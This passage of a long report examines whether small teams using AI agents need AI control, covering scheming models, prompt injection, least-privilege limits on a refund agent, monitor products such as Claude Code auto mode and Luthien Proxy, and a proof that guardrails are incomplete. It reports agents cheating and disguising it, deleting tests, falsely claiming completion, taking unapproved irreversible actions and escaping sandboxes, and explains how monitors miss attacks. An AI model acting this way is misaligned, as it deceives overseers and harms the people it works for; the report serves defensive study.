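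But as Dhyani acknowledged, a scheming model actively works against the safeguard. A filter might stop 95 of 100 accidental leaks because the agent doesn't try to disguise them, yet stop none of the leaks by a model that knows what the filter looks for. A good record against everyday faults is therefore a reason to use the filter, but little evidence that it would stop a scheming model.

Dhyani later became more doubtful about control. Many of the harms it targets, such as data theft or the quiet misuse of resources, are general security problems, and he came to think that many of the best remedies are not specific to AI. He also worried that if control simply blocks everything an agent does outside its task, an agent whose aims differ slightly from its user's has a reason to hide them. The Hugging Face agents offer some support for this worry. They tried to disguise their cheating because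 they expected the scorer to disqualify it.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, would extend control to any dangerous difference between a model's behaviour in testing and in deployment, whether or not it comes from a plan to fool the testers. The Hugging Face agents adopted goals from one another, which testers would never see if they examined one agent at a time. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal Mythos 5's behaviour, partly because they had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

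This version of control gives small teams more reason for concern, because every team's data, tools and instructions differ from those in the provider's tests. It is also harder to carry out than a control evaluation aimed at scheming, because testers can't list every way 100,000 customers' situations will differ from the test. They would have to choose a few differences that seem likely to matter.

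John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that control targets the wrong danger. He does not dispute colleagues' estimates that the first very powerful models have a 2% to 20% chance of scheming successfully. But he thinks most of the risk of human extinction comes from AI companies asking these models how to make far more capable systems safe. The models would produce plausible but poor work, which he calls slop, and the companies would believe it, build the more capable systems and lose control of them. Training makes this worse where work is hard to check, because it rewards whatever persuades the evaluators.

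Shlegeris replied that stopping early models from escaping or sabotaging research clearly reduces risk, and that Wentworth had given no convincing reason to devote less than about a fifth of safety research to it. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control. Another reply argued that humanity has to survive both the early models and the later ones, so reducing the early danger raises the overall chance of survival even if the later danger is much greater. Eight months later, Wentworth pointed out that neither he nor Shlegeris had properly argued the question that divides them, which is how likely scheming is in early powerful models and how hard it would be to fix.

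Their dispute is about human extinction, but Wentworth's point applies almost unchanged to a small team. A contract summary that omits an important clause can cost a firm more than any attack, and a monitor that watches for harmful actions isn't designed to flag it. The firm needs someone who understands contracts to check the summary. That check also gives some protection against scheming, since a model that did poor work on purpose would produce much the same summary. A control package doesn't replace the check, because it could stop every malicious action and still let through every bad summary.

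### One team's risk and everyone's

The case for control also depends on whose losses count. To take invented numbers, suppose a widely used model has a 0.1% chance each year of containing a hidden fault that costs a small team $50,000. The fault could be scheming or anything else that tests miss. The team's expected loss is 0.001 × $50,000, or $50 a year. If the team cares only about its average loss, it should pay at most $50 a year to eliminate the risk, and at most $25 for a safeguard that catches half of such faults, which is probably less than an hour of the founder's time costs.

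Now suppose 100,000 teams use the model. Their combined expected loss is $5 million a year. If their risks were independent, about 100 teams would lose $50,000 each in a typical year, and the total would usually fall between $4 million and $6 million. But all the teams share one model, so either all of them have the fault or none do. They lose nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $5 billion in the remaining year.

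The average loss is the same in both cases, but a shared loss is much harder to absorb. An insurer could cover 100 separate losses a year by charging each team a little over $50. To pay for the shared loss, it would need about 1,000 years of those premiums. The provider might not be able to compensate everyone either, and teams that failed together would seriously harm their customers and suppliers.

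This does not mean that every team should buy its own protection. If each spent $240 a year on a monitoring package, they would pay $24 million in total to avoid an expected loss of at most $5 million. The case for collective protection is strong because one measure can protect everyone. If the provider spent $1 million a year on checks that halved the chance of the fault, it would save its customers an expected $2.5 million a year. No single customer would pay for those checks, since its share of the benefit would be $25.

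Warnings have the same problem. If 1,000 teams watched their agents closely and each had an independent 1% chance of noticing the fault early, the chance that at least one would notice it would be above 99.99%. That team's warning could save the other 99,999 teams, but the team would do the work of watching and get almost none of that benefit. This calculation is optimistic about scheming, though, because monitors that share a blind spot would all miss the fault, and because copies of a model that followed one strategy, as Redwood's tests assume, could do their damage everywhere before anyone could pass on a warning.

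Real losses would vary more between teams than in the example. A team that uses the model only to draft newsletters has little to lose, and if only a tenth of the teams had given their agents enough access to do the damage, the shared loss would be $500 million. But a firm with $60,000 in the bank should value protection at more than $50, because a $50,000 loss could bankrupt it. The example also leaves out harm to people outside the firm, such as clients whose records leak, and a founder may not count that harm.

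Even a cautious founder has other, more likely losses to deal with first. If the same agent had a 2% chance each year of causing a $50,000 loss through error or overreach, the expected loss would be $1,000 a year, 20 times the expected loss from the hidden fault. A measure that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth $100 a year, twice as much as perfect protection against the hidden fault.

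## How much do ordinary security measures already cover?

Ordinary security measures can prevent most of the large losses that an agent could cause a small team, including many that a scheming model would cause on purpose. Limiting an agent's access to guard against mistakes, which are the more likely problem, also limits the harm it could do intentionally. For example, a support agent without permission to delete the customer database cannot do so by mistake, on an outsider's orders, or as part of its own plan.

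Nobody can yet tell reliably whether a model is scheming, but a limit that other software enforces works without anyone having to know. This is the best argument that small teams need good security rather than a separate discipline of AI control.

Written instructions don't offer the same protection, because they work only if the model follows them. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from September 2026 by Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees security products at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. "The model is never the control," they write. If a company only tells an agent to show each user the records that user may see, someone can persuade the agent to reveal others. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend that the company's software check the user's permissions when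 it retrieves records, so that those the user may not see never reach the model.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security, not as a standalone discipline. They advise this even though they also warn that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception and that agents may act differently during tests. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* also argues that agents need no new security paradigm, but AWS sells the tools it recommends, so the agencies' view is better evidence.

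But the agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many small teams already use agents for tasks outside that limit, and issuing refunds is probably outside it too.

A team planning for prompt injection already has to plan for a hostile model. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the problem may never go away. In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written website runs them. Programmers solved this by making the database treat whatever visitors type as data. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions in this way. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that text came from its owner or from a stranger's email.

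He therefore advises teams to assume that a successful attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow, and to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. A model under an attacker's direction is about as dangerous as a scheming model with the same tools, so limits designed to contain the attacker also restrain the scheming model. But an agent that reads only the firm's own files is fairly safe from outsiders, so a team that worries only about prompt injection might give it wide powers. A scheming model could abuse those powers without any outside attack.

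The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that on 16 October 2026 three US agencies defined a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks its operator's rules or safeguards. Harm from prompt injection does not count, because the attacker instructed it. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but the preparations they recommend include least privilege (giving a person or program only the access its task requires) and a strict list of permitted network connections. Both are standard security measures, so the new category seems to matter more for investigating incidents than for preventing them.

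### How the measures work

Least privilege tends to erode over time. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts to save trouble, and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An account left logged in on the agent's computer also counts as access.

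A separate test system lets an agent make its mistakes on a copy. This protects the live system only if the agent can't find a working key to it, and the agent at PocketOS found one. The copy should also contain invented customer records, since an agent can leak real records from a test system as easily as from a live one.

Backups can restore what an agent deletes, if the agent can't delete the backups too. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials can't access. But backups can't reverse a payment or a leak, and they expire. If a firm keeps 30 days of backups and nobody notices a corrupted record for 31 days, every surviving copy contains the corruption.

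Rittenhouse and Johnson consider refusing tool calls by default the most important measure for agents. Software placed between the agent and its tools blocks every action that is not on an approved list. An approved list is safer than a list of forbidden actions because it is easier for a founder to name the few things a support agent needs to do than everything it must never do. The software can also check the details of a request, allowing a refund of $40 but blocking one of $4,000. The NCSC recommends the same approach for network connections.

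Some actions an agent needs to take are irreversible, so a person should approve them first. The six agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal and the assistant could not reverse it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). An assistant that decides for itself when to ask may not recognise that such a step needs approval.

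The last measure is to avoid combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world in one agent. An outsider needs all three to steal data through an agent, because the untrusted content carries the instruction, the agent looks up the data, and a message sends it out. A scheming model does not need the untrusted content, so a team that wants protection from both should restrict the agent's access to data or its outgoing messages.

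A team also needs to be able to stop an agent immediately, or "pull the plug", as the NCSC puts it (Professional Security, *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*). For a small team, this may mean little more than knowing which key to cancel and making sure that two people can do it.

### A refund agent, one permission at a time

Suppose a five-person firm sells coffee equipment online. Its AI support agent reads customer email, looks up orders and issues refunds. To get it working quickly, the founder gives it the main key to the firm's payment account, full control of the order database and permission to email anyone.

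All the sums here are invented. The payment account holds $40,000, and the key can send that money anywhere. Rebuilding a deleted order database would cost $30,000. The firm has 20,000 customers, and leaking all their records would cost about $2 per customer, or $40,000, in notices, legal advice and lost business. In the worst case, the firm suffers all three losses, a total of $110,000.

The founder first makes the agent's access to the order database read-only. The agent can still look up orders but cannot delete them, so the largest possible loss falls to $80,000. A backup the agent cannot reach would protect the firm if this setting were wrong.

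Next, the founder replaces the payment key with a refund tool that returns money only to the card that paid for the order, up to $100 at a time. A person handles larger refunds. An outsider can no longer have the whole balance sent to an account of their choice. But the largest possible loss stays the same, because 400 refunds of $100 would still empty the account.

A daily limit solves this. The firm normally refunds about $300 a day, so the founder sets the limit at $500 and checks the refunds once a week. The agent could waste at most 7 × $500, or $3,500, before the next check. Together with the possible data leak, the largest loss is now $43,500.

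To prevent the leak, the founder follows David C's recommendation to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The software gives the agent one conversation at a time, with no memory of the others. It lets the agent look up only orders linked to the sender's address, and it sends replies only to that address. The agent still handles sensitive data, reads untrusted content and sends messages, but it has no one else's data to send. If a thief forges a customer's address, the reply goes to the real customer. Refunds are the only remaining risk, so the largest possible loss is $3,500.

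| Agent's access after each change | Money | Order database | Customer data | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | $40,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 |
| Read-only access to orders | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Refunds of up to $100, to the original card | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Refunds of up to $500 a day in total | $3,500 | $0 | $40,000 | $43,500 |
| Look-ups and replies for one customer at a time | $3,500 | $0 | $0 | $3,500 |

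The founder could go further and let the agent only prepare refunds for a person to issue, so that it could not lose any money without a person's approval. But someone would have to decide on about five refunds a day, most of them small, and the firm might reasonably prefer to risk $3,500. Checking the list daily would reduce the largest possible loss to $500 and might take less time.

These limits reduce the loss from every cause by the same proportion. In the earlier example, the yearly chance was 2% for a serious error and 0.1% for a hidden fault. If either caused the largest possible loss, the expected losses with full access would be $2,200 and $110 a year. With all the limits in place, they would be $70 and $3.50, so a control package that eliminated the hidden fault would be worth $3.50 a year to this firm.

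The sums leave out the harm the agent could do through what it tells customers, such as inventing a policy, as Cursor's bot did. They are also right only if the weekly check catches false refunds. If the agent issued an extra $30 of false refunds a day, the weekly total would rise from about $2,100 to $2,310, and a founder who glanced at the list would probably see nothing wrong. Over a year the firm would lose about $11,000, three times the supposed maximum. To catch this, the founder could match each refund to a returned parcel or a recorded complaint, an ordinary bookkeeping check that doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

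### What these measures leave

Some security measures rely much more than others on the model behaving well.

| Risk | Measure | Does it depend on the model's good behaviour? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted records | Read-only access, and backups out of the agent's reach | No | Changes since the last backup, and damage that nobody notices until the backups expire |
| Lost money | Limits in the payment software | No | False refunds below the limit that look normal |
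| Leaked customer data | Look-ups and replies for one customer at a time | No | Leaks to anyone who controls that customer's mailbox |
| Damage by a coding agent | A test copy without live keys, and a restricted network | Partly, since a capable agent may find a flaw in the barrier | Harmful code that passes review and goes live |
| Irreversible acts | Human approval | Partly, if the person relies on the agent's description | Approvals that people give without reading |
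| Poor work | Review by someone who knows the subject | Partly, since deliberate faults are harder to find | Faults that the reviewer misses |
| Any forbidden act | A written instruction to the model | Yes | The whole risk, whenever the model disregards the instruction |

Even the measures that don't depend on good behaviour can fail if someone sets them up badly. AWS claims that manipulating a model cannot bypass controls outside it, which is true only if those controls have no flaws. The NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the technical controls on them and escape from a sandbox, an isolated space for running software. In their October practices, the US agencies tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit such weaknesses.

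This limits the argument that a permission holds whatever the model intends, though probably only slightly for the refund agent, which has a few narrow tools and cannot run commands. An agent that writes and runs code can test the barriers around it far more thoroughly, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed what capable models can do with that freedom. A small team can reduce the danger by using the permission settings of an established hosting or payment service instead of building its own barriers.

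Ordinary security also relies on good behaviour when a team uses an agent's record to decide how much freedom to give it. AWS recommends that people make the final decision on high-stakes actions at first. As records show that the agent's recommendations match people's decisions, the company can let it do more alone. This works well for honest mistakes. If the agent makes 1,000 correct recommendations in a row, the owner can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below 0.3%. But a scheming model might behave well only while people were checking, so the same record would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards. AWS partly allows for this by keeping some limits permanent, however well the agent has performed, because the consequences of certain actions would be unacceptable.

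Human approval has the weakness that Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands exposed. AWS warns that too many requests make approval "reflexive rather than deliberate" and shift the blame to reviewers who never had a fair chance to catch the problem. Asking for approval less often helps. If the coffee firm makes 35 refunds a week and only one is above $100, the founder could review just that one instead of all 35.

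If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, such as "refund for a broken grinder", the founder is relying on the agent to describe its own request honestly. The payment software should instead show the order, the amount and the customer's original message.

Permissions can't prevent bad work without also preventing good work, because an agent uses the same access for both. The six agencies give the example of an agent tasked with maximizing a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. The agent achieves its goal using legitimate access, and the harm may not appear until an attacker exploits a weakness that an update would have fixed.

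Code review has the same problem on a larger scale. A coding agent can propose dozens of changes in an afternoon, according to AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*. At 15 minutes per change, a founder would need six hours to review 24 of them, and most founders would skim. Automated tests catch some faults, but they check only for problems that someone thought of. A team could also limit how many changes the agent proposes each day, but it would lose some of the speed it wanted.

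The hardest tasks are those that require broad access. In another of the agencies' examples, an organisation gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install software updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs, which record network traffic. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to. The organisation could have stored the logs where the agent couldn't change them, so even when a task requires broad access, a team can usually remove some of it.

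But some agents are useful mainly because their access is broad. A founder's personal assistant might need to read every email, consult every file and write to anyone. It would then combine sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication, and removing any of them would make it much less useful. Requiring the founder to approve each message would help, but only if the founder read the messages before approving them.

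The official advice for such cases is to consider not using an agent. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The NCSC advises that an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

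That advice is sound, but if the assistant saves the founder five hours a week and an hour is worth $50, giving it up costs $13,000 a year. The founder would notice that loss every week, while the harm may never happen, so many founders will probably keep the assistant and leave its access as it is.

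## What do off-the-shelf control packages do, and who has used them?

A founder who keeps an assistant with broad access can install software to monitor or restrict it. Packaged control for live systems comes in four main forms: guardrail libraries, gateways, isolated environments, and safeguards that providers build into their own coding agents. Other packages are research testbeds. UK AISI's *Introducing ControlArena* describes ControlArena as a library for running control experiments, so installing it does not protect a live system.

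### Libraries, gateways and isolated environments

A guardrail is a filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs using rules or a classifier, and a guardrail library lets developers add these filters to an application. Cupcake, a library for coding agents, turns the written rules a team already gives its agent into checks on the agent's actions. A check can block an action, change it, log a warning or hold it until a person approves. Unlike the written instructions that failed at SaaStr and PocketOS, these checks don't depend on the agent obeying them. Which of these things Cupcake can do depends on the agent. For example, it can change an action in Claude Code but not in Cursor.

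Other libraries screen chatbot conversations for abuse, personal data or prompt injection. Luthien, which makes a competing product, points out that these libraries examine each exchange separately. So they could miss a pattern that develops over a session, such as an agent deleting tests it wrote an hour earlier.

A gateway sits between an application and the model and passes requests and answers between them. It can log every exchange and block personal data or passwords before they leave the company's network, according to agentgateway's *Claude Code CLI proxy*. When an agent runs a command, the gateway receives the command the model requested and the result the agent sent back, but not a full record of what the command did on the computer.

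The gateway also misses any traffic that takes another route. In Wazuh's *Local proxy & autoconfig*, the automatic set-up option for Claude Code covers only the command-line version. Wazuh designed its more general setting to fail open, so if the gateway stops working, the agent connects directly to the provider and carries on unmonitored. This keeps developers productive, but an empty log could mean either that nothing suspicious happened or that the traffic never reached the gateway.

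A sandbox, or isolated environment, limits what an agent can reach, whatever the agent's intentions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in one by default. The operating system usually confines the agent to the current project's files, and network access is off, according to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*. A user can remove both restrictions with OpenAI's "danger-full-access" setting. Independent developers also make such tools. *httpjail* (Willison, 2025) describes an experimental one that applies rules set by the user to an agent's web requests and blocks most other traffic.

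GitHub is unusually clear about the limits of the firewall around its coding agent. The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, and only in GitHub's hosted environment. It doesn't cover tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, such as an email tool. GitHub adds that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and that customers should not consider it "a comprehensive security solution".

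Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because each new thing the agent needs to do requires another permission. Any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. A sandbox would therefore do little for the founder's personal assistant, which needs broad access to be useful.

### Safeguards built into coding agents

Anthropic has published more about its built-in safeguard than most vendors have about theirs. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two filters. One scans the material the agent reads and adds a warning if it finds hidden instructions. The other is a classifier, itself a Claude model, that reviews the agent's actions before they happen. Reading files and editing those in the current project need no review, but most other actions do. The classifier compares each action it reviews with the user's request and with more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying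 data, sending it outside the company or switching off logs.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use explanations to get an action approved. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode also suspends any very broad permissions the user has granted. Anthropic found that in June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had rules that let the agent run practically any code without asking.

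The classifier runs a quick check, then a slower one on whatever the quick check flags. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, adding the slower check raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for about one-twentieth as many false alarms. That may suit a busy developer, but a team that cared more about safety than speed might have chosen differently.

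A safeguard's catch rate, the share of harmful actions it stops, depends on the test. Auto mode stopped 83% of those real cases and 94% of synthetic attempts to steal data. In the later experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved. Apollo Research then planted synthetic attacks in recorded coding work, and the classifier stopped 93% of them after improvements.

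Apollo's test comes closest to a control evaluation, because its attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude. But Apollo inserted attacks into existing work, whereas a control evaluation would train a model to look for its own way past the safeguard. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch overreach and honest mistakes. Anthropic lists a model pursuing its own goals as a possible threat, but says it does not currently see this in practice.

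Another test shows how a good result can reflect the model more than the safeguard. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try prompt injections on its latest models, and none succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded with the safeguard off, so there was very little for auto mode to stop.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main targets as leaks of private data, searches for passwords, broad weakening of security and irreversible destruction. Auto-review does not check actions that the sandbox already permits, so an agent could ruin the files in its own project without review.

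OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review on, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it examines. These figures measure the feature's convenience but not how many of the approved actions were harmful.

There is little evidence about who uses these products, particularly among small teams. The customers Anthropic names for auto mode include Adobe and Garner Health, which has 550 employees. Many small teams probably use it too, since it is the default on the Team plan. For open-source packages, Luthien cites stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as a sign of adoption, including more than 20,000 for Guardrails AI. However, people can star a package to bookmark it without ever installing it.

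Even detailed customer reports can be hard to interpret. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a refusal by auto mode, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But the classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions. If those errors were independent, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false refusal, so false alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure.

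### Why no set of guardrails is complete

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, by NIST's Apostol Vassilev, appeared in a peer-reviewed magazine. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

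Vassilev treats a guardrail as a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. He considers the statement "no program of n bits or fewer can produce this prompt". A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs are that short, so the statement must be true of some forbidden prompts.

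Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of those prompts. A program could then go through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof, and print the first prompt the checker confirms. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, this program needs only the number n, which takes about 20 bits if n is a million. So a program far shorter than a million bits would produce a prompt that no program that short can produce, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement, even where it is true.

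Strictly, this proof is about the length of programs, not harm. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, but that requires a further step, because a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about the programs that could produce it. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, but it would be useless. The stronger evidence that useful filters have gaps is practical, including the large and growing record of successful attacks that Vassilev also cites. Testing can't find every gap, because even a 20-word prompt drawn from 1,000 common words has 10⁶⁰ possible forms. Attackers can also target the monitors themselves.

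But an incomplete filter can still be useful, for example by stopping 90 of 100 attempted leaks. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find the gaps, and defenders can close the ones they know about with each update. Vassilev aims to make finding a new weakness require more resources than attackers have. He recommends constantly searching for weaknesses, updating the guardrails when new ones are found, and preparing to limit the damage and recover when an attack gets through.

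A small team can prepare for failures on its own, using the measures that protected the coffee firm, but it will mostly depend on the vendor to find weaknesses and issue updates. It should therefore care more about how often the vendor updates a package than about how many rules the package contains. A widely used package may get better maintenance, but an attacker who finds a weakness in it can reuse the attack on every customer who has not yet updated.

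Vassilev's definition of a guardrail is broad enough to include access controls, but some guardrails are much harder to get around with clever wording than others. A filter that decides whether a message "sounds malicious" has to interpret language, while software that enforces the coffee firm's daily limit on refunds only has to add them up.

### Luthien's attempt to reach ordinary developers

Luthien is the best documented attempt to bring AI control to ordinary developers. Dhyani, a former Meta and Amazon engineer, founded it in January 2025. Scott Wofford, who had spent nearly a decade at Amazon, joined him that March.

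Dhyani thought that control research relied too much on simplified laboratory settings and that real use would expose problems researchers had not foreseen. He also thought AI companies would be more likely to adopt control if it was already a respected engineering practice. Many applications reach models through the same few interfaces, so one layer of software at those interfaces could cover them all.

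*Luthien's Approach to Prosaic AI Control in 21 Points* (March 2025) argues that many bad outcomes are too hard to define for fixed rules to catch, but that an AI can often recognise them because judging an output is generally easier than producing one. Luthien acknowledged that this might not hold for outputs designed to fool the judge.

Luthien ultimately had in mind customers inside AI companies, rather than ordinary developers. Wofford's plan describes a safety-minded employee at a fictional AI company in 2027, who has a few hours to install a safeguard and cannot slow the model down or spend much money. Luthien meant to use everyday coding to build and test what she would need.

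Luthien Proxy is a free gateway between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers. Luthien advertised that it logged every request and response with a delay of about 5 to 15 milliseconds, and that it could ask a second model whether the agent had followed the team's rules. The start-up co-founder quoted on its website wanted it because he had to correct the agent's choice of installation tool several times a day, which was annoying but not dangerous.

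Between June and August 2025, Luthien interviewed nine developers, who complained of agents that deleted tests to make broken code pass, ignored instructions or falsely claimed to have finished. By February 2026, 65 potential users had expressed interest, Luthien had guided four through setting up the software, and a consulting firm was discussing a pilot. Luthien acknowledged that it had no data on whether people kept using the product or whether it worked. Nine interviews are enough to show that these complaints exist but not how common they are, and people who express interest may never use the product.

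Luthien built the first version of its software from scratch, then switched to LiteLLM for much of the work in August 2025. This made the control rules too complicated, so in October Luthien moved the central parts back into its own code and kept LiteLLM only as a library. The software still depended on LiteLLM, which attackers later compromised.

More changes followed in January 2026 after discussions with Redwood. Shlegeris asked why Luthien didn't put its controls in the scaffold, the software that runs the agent and has more information about the agent's work. He accepted that a gateway could be useful as one layer, because a scheming model that could alter its own scaffold might switch off any monitoring there.

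The non-profit's published spending totals $164,279. About 87% went on salaries, contractors and related costs, and only $5,673 on software, AI and infrastructure. The total excludes Luthien PBC, a for-profit company the founders started in 2026 with investors' money. The non-profit's money paid for a working product, but by Dhyani's account most of the daily work went into compatibility, unusual cases and making the software easier to understand. A small team that built its own gateway would probably face much of this work, even if every component were free.

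### Why its founder left

In mid-2026 Dhyani announced that Luthien Proxy was ready for use with Claude Code and that he was leaving the project. So many developers had moved to Claude Code that a product that worked with any application had lost much of its appeal. Tools inside Claude Code also had better information about what the agent was doing than Luthien did. Permission lists, custom checks and eventually auto mode were solving many of the problems Luthien was built to solve.

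He had also come to think that intervening between an agent and its model had few good uses. Monitoring was one of the most promising uses, but he did not expect to improve it in ways that would matter for the most dangerous systems.

The last problem was the provider's terms. After OpenClaw, an open-source agent, suddenly became popular, Anthropic and other providers restricted the use of their subscriptions through unapproved third-party software. Luthien Proxy was third-party software, so in theory Claude subscribers could no longer use it to check Claude without Anthropic's approval. Enforcement was not strict at first, but Dhyani could not guarantee that customers' accounts would not be suspended.

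Although one founder left, Luthien PBC still maintains the product under Wofford, and Dhyani thinks Wofford has promising ideas for it.

Luthien's difficulties are also weak evidence about whether control works. Luthien never published a catch rate, so the cause could be a poor product, a sound product in the wrong place, or developers who didn't mind their agents' faults enough to install anything. Dhyani favors the explanation that better-placed tools took over. This is consistent with the spread of built-in safeguards, but it is also the most flattering explanation for a founder to give, and outsiders can't check it without figures on how many users stayed.

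Providers can build a safeguard into the agent, turn it on by default and stop charging for it, as Anthropic did with auto mode, so an independent package has to offer something more. Its main advantage is independence, since Claude Code's classifier is a Claude model and could share a blind spot with the agent it checks. But independence helps most with hidden faults, and the developers Luthien interviewed complained about visible ones.

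### Early use as practice

Luthien argued for adopting control before it is strictly necessary because practice on small problems would prepare people for serious ones. Each use would show how much delay people tolerate, which alarms they ignore and what breaks when the software is used for real work. A member of Anthropic's control team told Luthien that few people were working on monitors and that AI companies would find it easier to import a proven approach than to build one from scratch.

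But what people learn from small problems may not transfer to larger ones. Luthien recognised that its two intended groups of users wanted different things. Developers with an annoying agent want gentle warnings and almost no false alarms. An AI company worried about scheming would accept many more false alarms, block suspicious actions and have people investigate them. Working with the developers would teach Luthien to keep false alarms rare, which is nearly the opposite of what the AI company would need.

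Dhyani eventually doubted his own argument, concluding that further work on the proxy was unlikely to yield lessons that would make control of dangerous systems much more effective. He still thought practice mattered, and was reassured that AI companies were now getting plenty of it by running safeguards in their own products.

That weakens the case for asking small teams to install control packages for the sake of practice. Anthropic can learn from far more sessions than Luthien's users could have provided, and it can change both the model and the safeguard in response. A small team could still add to what the field knows by reporting failures that its provider missed, but someone on the team would have to read the logs, and installing a package does not give anyone time to do that.

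## Can a small team run control on a model it does not own?

A small team can run some AI control on a model it rents. It can usually record what its agent does, and if it built the agent, it can block some actions. But it can't look inside the model, and it rarely has anyone with time to read a monitor's alerts. Providers are better placed to do both. OpenAI and Anthropic now monitor some of their customers' use, though they know little about what each customer wants.

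### What a renter can see and stop

Many safeguards proposed in control research are designed for deployers who can observe, record and interrupt every relevant part of the system. In *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, Zhen Wen Lim, an adviser on AI safety who has worked in the payments industry, divides that access into four layers and examines what access a customer who rents a model usually has at each.

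| Layer | Full access | What a renting customer usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Control over what the model learned from | Control of its own data, but no view of the provider's training data |
| Model | The weights and internal workings, and the power to change them | Nothing |
| Infrastructure | Computers the customer controls or can inspect | Little, perhaps a promise about the country where its data stays |
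| Interaction | Records of everything the model reads, writes and does, and a chance to stop each action | Inputs, outputs and tool calls, but rarely the model's internal steps |

Lim has in mind regulated institutions, which can negotiate with a provider over records and updates. A five-person firm generally has to accept standard terms. But if it writes its own agent, it has an advantage at the interaction layer. A rented model can only request a refund from the firm's own program, which can record, check and refuse the request. The coffee firm's refund tool, which rejects anything over the daily limit, is a simple checkpoint of this kind.

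A firm that buys a finished agent running on the seller's computers may have no such checkpoint. It can set whatever permissions the seller offers, and it may get a record of the agent's actions afterwards.

A check made after an action can record it but not prevent it. If a monitor reads the log at 9:05 and finds that the agent emailed the client list to a stranger at 9:00, the firm can warn its clients and cancel the agent's credentials, but it can't recall the email. The record is still useful, because without it the firm might not learn of the leak or be able to work out how it happened.

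The provider may also replace the model in an update, unless the team can lock the version it uses. If it does, results from a test the team ran in March may not hold for the model its agent uses in April.

### How much access matters

To estimate the effect of each kind of access, Lim simulated a payments operator whose AI agent sorts disputed transactions. The agents were simple programs, not language models. An honest agent made occasional mistakes, a careless one was overconfident and made many, and a stealthy one chose whichever failures the operator was least able to see.

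Lim ran each agent under 20 access profiles and ten safeguards, and varied the monitor's sensitivity and how many cases people could review. With five repetitions, this gave 27,000 combinations of 50 synthetic cases each, or 1.35 million cases in total. Failures that counted as catastrophic ranged from a wrong decision on one dispute to a recommendation that could disturb settlement between banks.

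| Access | Catastrophic failures | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint before actions | 5.53% | 0.47% of interventions succeeded |
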